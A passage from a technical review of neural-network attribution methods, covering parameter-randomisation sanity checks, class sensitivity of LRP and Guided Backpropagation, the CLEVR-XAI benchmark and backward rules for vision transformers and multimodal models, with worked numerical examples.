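where n_S and n_L are the sizes of the small and large groups. For groups of equal size and K = 10, this is about 3%. With nine times as many small activations as large ones, it is about 9%. Regions with large activations will therefore usually dominate the output of a random upper part as well. The result applies to one unit, but Binder and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12 and randomised the rest, and LRP still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish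 while leaving water and grass dark.

These arguments explain why a good map might change only moderately, but not why the maps for two classes are almost identical in an unchanged, trained network. Neither that comparison nor the measure of cosine similarity convergence involves random weights. The evidence from class sensitivity therefore remains valid even if the parameter randomisation test is as flawed as its critics think.

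### Small activations and missing weights

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested the account based on large activations. They ran Guided Backpropagation, Rectified Gradient and the z+ rule on a trained VGG-16, starting the backward pass at a chosen layer from either the largest 10% of the activations or the smallest 10% of those above zero. When the pass started near the input, the two choices led to different results. When it started at higher layers, the difference shrank to zero, and both gave the usual map.

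They concluded that large activations do not cause the insensitivity. The experiment shows that the map does not depend on the large activations of the layer where the signal starts. However, the signal still passes through all the layers below, where large activations attract more of it, so they may still influence the map there. For the z+ rule, the rank-one theorem also predicts this result, since the starting signal should stop affecting the map once enough layers lie below it.

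Their other experiment tested the rank-one account. They argued that if the lower layers fix the map's pattern, no change to the upper layers should alter it. They set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had preserved it.

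Zheng and colleagues take this as support for their theory, in which random weights keep the signal aligned with the activations but removing weights does not. But removing weights can also violate the theorem's premises. For example, if the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) loses its two smaller weights, its columns become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the signals no longer mix. Removing weights in fully connected layers also leaves only a few units through which the signal can re-enter the convolutional layers, so large parts of the image may receive no signal.

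The experiment is therefore evidence against VGG-16 having one fixed map for the whole image, but it is compatible with convergence at each position, which is what Sixt and colleagues measured. A better objection to the rank-one account is that it does not cover Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient, which show the same insensitivity without non-negative matrices.

### Attempts to repair the test

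Binder and colleagues suggest ignoring the parts of the image that the lower layers don't respond to and whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define in general and would have to be adapted to each architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the 2018 results. If the object that determines the label is also the most prominent thing in the picture, a trained and a random network may both respond to it, so similar maps don't prove that a method ignores the weights. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised. In their image tests, every method that leaves the gradient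 unmodified reacted to randomisation. They count DeepLIFT among these methods, which agrees with its 2020 result.

Recent papers still run the test but disagree about the measure. *Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM because of the objections by Binder and colleagues, and instead uses edge directions and the rank correlation of absolute values. This only partly meets the objections, because they apply especially to absolute values. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM but treats the test as one diagnostic among others, and randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16.

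Cosine similarity can be high even when two maps highlight different patches to the reader. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a smooth map without negative values kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after all the parameters had been randomised. But the overlap between the top 10% of patches before and after was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. A similarity of 0.96 between such maps is therefore weak evidence of insensitivity, although this weakness does not account for values within a millionth of 1.

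### Remedies in the backward rules

In the small network, the contrastive version of Excitation Backpropagation separates the two classes perfectly. It subtracts the map for an imaginary "not this class" output from the map for the class, which gives (0.8, −0.8) for class A and about (−0.43, 0.43) for class B. After the negative values are removed, the map highlights only the first input for class A and only the second for class B.

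The subtraction leaves a smaller difference in a deeper network. If three layers each use the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two maps, each scaled to sum to 1, are (14/27, 13/27) and (13/27, 14/27). Their difference is (1/27, −1/27), and with ten layers it would be about 1/59,000. Rescaling makes the difference visible again, but the picture then shows a tiny remainder of the backward pass. Contrastive LRP, proposed in 2018, subtracts the map for all the other classes and has the same limitation. Sixt and colleagues conclude that both methods increase class sensitivity without removing the underlying convergence.

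Mixed rules use basic LRP in the fully connected layers and a positive-weight rule in the layers below, so they prevent the convergence only in the upper layers. In VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the upper weights changes the maps, but mainly by making regions brighter or darker.

ResNet-50 benefits less from mixing the rules. It has only one fully connected layer, and the averaging step below it sends the convolutional layers the same signal at every position. Sixt and colleagues found that the maps then converged across the whole image.

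DeepLIFT avoids the problem because its positive and negative signals mix at every negative weight. This is a limited advance for modified backpropagation, since in the simplest case DeepLIFT is the same as gradient × input, which never had the problem. Sixt and colleagues suggest that backpropagating negative relevance might increase class sensitivity. It may also make the maps noisier, since in their results for the αβ rule, the setting that gave negative weights the most influence also produced the noisiest maps.

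## How the methods score on convolutional networks and transformers

Several rules that lack class sensitivity still do well on other metrics. Their maps barely change with the class, but they can mark the right object, and covering the marked pixels can greatly weaken the prediction.

### Three kinds of score

A ground-truth score measures how much of a saliency map falls on the part of the image that the network must use. It does not alter the image or the network, but it requires a task in which researchers know which part that is. They rarely know this for photographs, because a classifier may rely on the background.

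A removal score measures how far the network's output falls when the pixels ranked highest by the map are replaced with a neutral value such as grey. It requires no assumption about which pixels a good map should highlight. However, an image with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the holes themselves may cause part of the fall.

Remove and Retrain avoids this problem by training a new network on the altered images, but it measures how much information the remaining pixels contain. Suppose two pixels each reveal the class and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first pixel highest. A new network trained without that pixel learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct map gets a bad score.

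The same method can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another. According to Arras and colleagues, the 2019 paper that introduced Remove and Retrain found the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no better than a random ranking. On their own ground-truth benchmark a year later, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were among the best methods.

### The CLEVR-XAI benchmark

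That benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A program creates both the scenes and the questions, so the correct object for each question is known. The 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", each concern one object, whose pixels form the ground-truth mask. The other 100,000 questions are more complex and involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations.

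The network has four convolutional layers for the image, a separate part that encodes the question, and fully connected layers that combine the two and choose one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues scored the maps only for correct answers, and one of their examples shows why. When asked for the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", and the LRP map highlighted a brown cylinder. The map probably showed the source of the error, even though none of it fell on the ball.

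They used two measures. If R_p is a pixel's score, G the mask, K the number of pixels in the mask, and P_K the K highest-scoring pixels in the image, then

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p},\qquad \text{rank accuracy}=\frac{|P_K\cap G|}{K}.$$

The average target covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map that ignored the image would score about 0.03 on either measure. The table gives the 2020 results for simple questions. Its last column counts everything that falls on any object in the scene, not just on the target.

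| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| z+ rule, separate rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z+ rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Dividing the first column by the last shows roughly how well a method distinguishes the target from the other objects. The result is 0.89 for both versions of the z+ rule, 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation, about 0.74 for the gradient, and 0.73 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients highlights almost none of the background but is no better than the gradient at distinguishing between objects.

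The benchmark assumes that the network looks at the object the question is about. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can only be answered from that object. The scores changed little, with a mass accuracy of 0.87 for the best version of LRP and 0.49 for the gradient. The methods also ranked in much the same order on complex questions. However, Sixt and Landgraf later found that the z+ maps on this task change with the question but not visibly with the answer.

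Arras and colleagues also chose the variant of each method that scored best on the benchmark. For mass accuracy, the best way to combine the three colour channels involved squaring their values, which favours concentrated maps. The gradient's best variant squared the values once more. If an object pixel has a value of 3 and a background pixel a value of 1, the object's share of the total is 75% without squaring, 90% after squaring once and 99% after squaring twice. The gradient scored below Guided Backpropagation even with this extra squaring. Rank accuracy is better for comparing the rules because it depends only on the order of the pixels, and all these methods combined the channels in the same way.

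### Changing one part of a rule at a time

If a method's weights, factors and input step in the common formula determined its rank, changing one of them should have a predictable effect.

On CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backpropagation, which adds the backward mask to the gradient, had a rank accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for the gradient alone. But the advantage depends on the size of the object. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient had the higher mass accuracy (0.82 against 0.76), while Guided Backpropagation still had the higher rank accuracy.

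The formula predicts DeconvNet's failure best. DeconvNet's maps depend on the image only through max-pooling switches, and this network has no max-pooling. When the rule was applied at every ReLU, accuracy was close to zero. The 0.18 in the table comes from applying the rule only in the convolutional layers, so the forward masks in the fully connected layers still let the image and question affect the map. Guided Backpropagation restricted to the same layers scored about 0.48.

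Changing the input step can matter more than changing the backward rule. Multiplying the gradient by the input lowered mass accuracy from 0.49 to 0.43. Arras and colleagues expected that it would have raised accuracy if they had shifted the pixel values to average zero, because the grey background would then have been close to zero and multiplication would have removed it. The input step in Integrated Gradients uses a reference image. Replacing a black reference with the average colour of the training images raised the method's mass accuracy from 0.27 to 0.71.

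The scores also depend on which rule is used in which layer. Using the separate rule for pixels in the first layer raised the z+ rule's mass accuracy from 0.80 to 0.85. Replacing the z+ rule with the ε rule in the last three layers made little difference, but replacing it in all the fully connected layers consistently lowered the scores.

Using the ε rule in every layer did very badly in the 2020 CLEVR-XAI study. In the 2026 comparison in *Playing the Network Backward*, it was the best of the established methods at locating objects with VGG-16, and the best of all methods when pixels were removed. The two studies used different networks and tasks, and the 2020 study fixed ε at 0.001, while the 2026 study tuned each method's parameters. A method's place in the formula can explain particular failures, such as DeconvNet's, but it does not determine how the method ranks in every study.

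### Removing pixels from a map that ignores the class

Guided Backpropagation and several LRP rules beat the gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions, even though these methods' maps hardly depend on the class. They did well despite this mainly because related classes share most of their evidence.

Suppose the logits for two dog breeds are

$$f_1 = 10\,\text{body}+2\,\text{ears},\qquad f_2 = 10\,\text{body}+\text{tail},$$

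and each feature has the value 1 in the image. A single map that ranks the body first serves both classes. Removing the body lowers the first logit from 12 to 2 and the second from 11 to 1, so the map gets an excellent removal score for either breed. But the first breed still leads by 1, as it did before, because the body has no effect on the choice between them.

In the small network, the z+ rule ranks the first input above the second for both classes. This is right for class A, where setting the first input to zero lowers the logit from 4 to 3 and setting the second to zero raises it to 6. It is wrong for class B, where setting the first input to zero lowers the logit from 6 to 3 and setting the second to zero lowers it to 2. A test that only measures how fast the predicted class's score falls would hardly penalise this error, because zeroing the first input still produces three-quarters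 of the fall that zeroing the second does.

Multiplying the scores by the input can also reverse their ranking. Guided Backpropagation gives (2, 3) for class B, which correctly ranks the second input higher. After multiplication, the scores are (4, 3), so the first input wrongly ranks higher.

Zheng and colleagues offer a related explanation based on input alignment. In their account, many active units respond to a high-scoring pixel, so removing it disrupts many units. This would lower the score of almost any class the image supports.

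If only the removal score matters, one can optimise it directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that search for the regions with the greatest effect on the output, and such methods now lead on these tests. A simple greedy search adds one region at a time and tries every remaining region at each step. With the 64 regions used for image classification in the paper, this takes up to 2,080 forward passes, while a backward rule takes one forward and one backward pass. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the search tries the same changes that the test then measures.

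### Feeding the map back into the network

Key Information Sufficiency, proposed by Zheng and colleagues in 2025, uses the map itself as an input. They rescale the map to the image's range of pixel values, run the network on it, and compare the result with that for the original image. Let c be the list of contributions that the features in front of the last layer make to the decision, each being a feature's value times its weight. Let c* be the same list when the map is the input. The measure is

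$$S = 1-\frac{\lVert c^{*}-c\rVert_1}{\lVert c\rVert_1},$$

where the double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute values. If the map produces the same contributions as the image, S is 1. For contributions of (3, 2, −1) from the image and (2, 2, −1) from the map, S is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. If all the contributions vanish, S is 0, and it becomes negative when the map changes them by more than their original total.

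They tested it with Guided Backpropagation on a ResNet-18 that had an accuracy of 92.47%. The dataset is given as CIFAR-10 in the paper's text but as ImageNet in the caption of the result, and the accuracy fits CIFAR-10. The values of S formed two peaks, one above zero and one below. Correctly classified images were more common in the upper peak, and errors were more common in the lower one. The paper shows this in a plot but gives no number for the strength of the relationship.

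For comparison, they kept the original image but removed pixels whose scores were below the average. The resulting measure only weakly separated correct from incorrect predictions. Removing pixels whose scores had small absolute values worked better, but not as well as feeding in the map. They take this as evidence that negative values in a Guided Backpropagation map carry information about the image, as one would expect if the map is partly a copy of the image.

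This result could occur even if the map does not explain the network's decision. A Guided Backpropagation map resembles a line drawing of the image, so S may largely measure whether the network still recognises the object in a drawing. Networks would probably recognise drawings of easy images more often, and they also make fewer errors on those images. Comparing the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector would help distinguish these explanations.

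Zheng and colleagues also applied the measure to networks with backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training that make a network choose the attacker's class. The map alone was enough to reproduce the decision for two types of trigger but not for two others, apparently because the latter only work together with the rest of the image. Tests that use only the simplest triggers as ground truth would miss this difference.

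### Rules for networks without ReLUs

Most transformers use a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. A common one, the GELU, multiplies the weighted sum z by a gate Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The gate takes values between 0 and 1, so no unit is completely active or inactive. The forward mask, which is both the slope of a ReLU and the ratio of its output to its input, therefore has two possible replacements:

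$$\text{slope}=\Phi(z)+z\,\varphi(z),\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{z\,\Phi(z)}{z}=\Phi(z),$$

where φ is the Gaussian density.

| Weighted sum | Output | Ratio | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

Replacing GELU's derivative with the ratio of its output to its input amounts to holding the gate at its value for this image. The same replacement turns the gradient into the ε rule. It also preserves completeness. For a network consisting of a single GELU with an input of 1, the ratio times the input is 0.84, which equals the output, while gradient × input gives 1.08. *Playing the Network Backward* also treats GELU gates as fixed when it extends the αβ rule to transformers.

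Backward masks can still be applied, but the argument for them is weaker because activations can be negative. If a unit in the last hidden layer has an activation of −0.16 and a backward signal of −1, their product is 0.16, so the unit supports the class. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation would still block its signal. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 would let it pass, so it would no longer match Guided Backpropagation. The z+ rule also splits into two versions, because a negative activation makes a positive contribution through a negative weight. Filtering by contribution keeps that term, while filtering by weight removes it.

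### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. An attention layer computes, for each token, a weighted average of values computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over scores computed from pairs of tokens, so the weights depend on the image, as the values do.

Many backward rules for transformers treat these attention weights as constants. Suppose two patches have values of 4 and 1 and attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first patch contributes 3 to the weighted average and the second contributes 0.25, for a total of 3.25. With the attention weights fixed, the attention step is an ordinary layer of weights, so the LRP rules apply to it directly. The resulting map explains what the attention layer passed on, but not why the first patch received three times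 as much weight as the second.

Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the average of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. The features (3, 1) have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become (1, −1). Doubling them to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again. Apart from the effect of a small stabilising constant, rescaling the input doesn't change the output, so gradient × input sums to zero across the layer, whatever the output is.

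Holding the average and the standard deviation fixed removes the problem. The first output is then (3 − 2)/1, where the first feature contributes 3 and a constant contributes −2. LRP treats the constant as a bias. But a bias can absorb a lot of relevance, so the patches' scores may not add up to the logit.

### The αβ rule on ViT-B/16

The game in *Playing the Network Backward* reproduces the αβ rule when a parameter called the temperature, T, is 1. Lower temperatures concentrate relevance on the largest contributions. If we ignore biases and the stabiliser, the rule raises each contribution to the power 1/T before calculating the shares. At T = 1, unit 1 in the small network gives 67% of its relevance to the first input and 33% to the second. At T = 0.4, the shares are 85% and 15%.

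The 2026 study tested this variant on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that works with patches of 16×16 pixels. The study used 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects and measured the share of each map inside the outline, the classifier's score as the top 20% of pixels were replaced, and the largest change in the map when the image changed slightly. The ordinary αβ rule used fixed settings of α = 2 and β = 1, and the gradient has no settings. The other methods in the table used the settings that located objects best on 50 other photographs.

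| Method | Share on object (higher is better) | Removal (lower is better) | Map instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| αβ rule, temperature 1 | 0.509 | 6.97 | 0.166 |
| αβ variant, temperature 0.4 | 0.711 | 7.48 | 0.729 |
| γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 |

AttnLRP is a version of LRP that also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights. It did best on removal, while the low-temperature variant did best at locating objects. That variant differs from the ordinary αβ rule in temperature and also lowers the attention scores of patches that are sensitive to noise. Raising only the temperature from 0.3 to 1, with the other settings kept as chosen, reduced the share on the object from 0.723 to 0.461.

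Sharper maps located objects better but scored worse on removal and were less stable. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that sharpening can discard evidence that the network used but that lies outside the object's outline. Tuning the variant's settings for removal instead improved its removal score only to 6.78, still behind the γ rule and AttnLRP.

With the same settings, sending the full gradient through the attention layers lowered the share on the object from 0.711 to 0.624. The variant's advantage extended beyond ImageNet to Pascal VOC, another set of photographs with outlined objects. There it scored 0.459 without further tuning, while the best other method scored 0.413 after being tuned on that dataset. On convolutional networks, the variant led clearly for VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613) but only very slightly for ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711).

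### Gradients of the attention weights

Another approach for transformers backpropagates only as far as the attention weights, not to the pixels. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that write answers to questions about images. For each word of an answer and each layer, it computes how the word's logit would change with the attention paid to each image patch.

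An attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights, and some heads mainly process text. DEX-AR therefore weights each head by its largest gradient for an image patch minus its largest gradient for a piece of text, and sets negative differences to zero. A head with 0.5 for image patches and 0.2 for text gets a weight of 0.3, while a head with 0.3 and 0.6 gets a weight of zero. Like a backward mask, this filter depends on the backward signal, but it keeps or removes a whole head at a time.

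For LLaVA-1.5, the filter raised the contrast between object and background on Pascal VOC from 1.64 to 3.64 on a logarithmic scale. Selecting heads by their average gradients instead of their largest ones lowered the contrast to 1.09, which is worse than with no filter, so selecting heads helps only if the criterion is good.

Masking negative gradients within a head is closer to what DeconvNet does at a ReLU. Its effect on a score depends partly on how the map is rescaled afterwards. DEX-AR rescales its maps so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose three patches have combined gradients of 0.6, 0 and −0.3, and only the first shows the object. Rescaling gives (1, 0.33, 0), so the patch with no influence appears brighter than the one that counts against the word, and 75% of the map's total lies on the object. Setting the negative gradient to zero before rescaling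 gives (1, 0, 0), which improves the score by raising that share to 100%, but the map no longer distinguishes the second patch from the third.

On LLaVA-1.5, DEX-AR's maps overlapped with the outlined objects by 36.34% (shared area divided by total area), compared with 28.90% for Grad-CAM, a widely used method that weights a layer's activations by averaged gradients. Bousselham and colleagues choose the best of 20 brightness thresholds for each image, which makes all the methods look better than they would in use. On another model, PaliGemma, DEX-AR led the next method by only 0.23 percentage points, and Grad-CAM placed more of its map on the objects than DEX-AR did.

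The removal test measures how uncertain the model becomes about the correct words as up to 90% of the pixels are removed. The score is the area under the curve of this uncertainty divided by its original value, so a model whose uncertainty never changed would score 0.9. For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, removing the pixels that DEX-AR ranked highest gave 2.31, against 2.17 for raw attention weights. On VQAv2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the methods all scored between 0.88 and 0.93. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels instead, where a lower score is better, separated them more clearly, with scores ranging from 0.77 for DEX-AR, Grad-CAM and one other method to 0.89 for raw attention weights.
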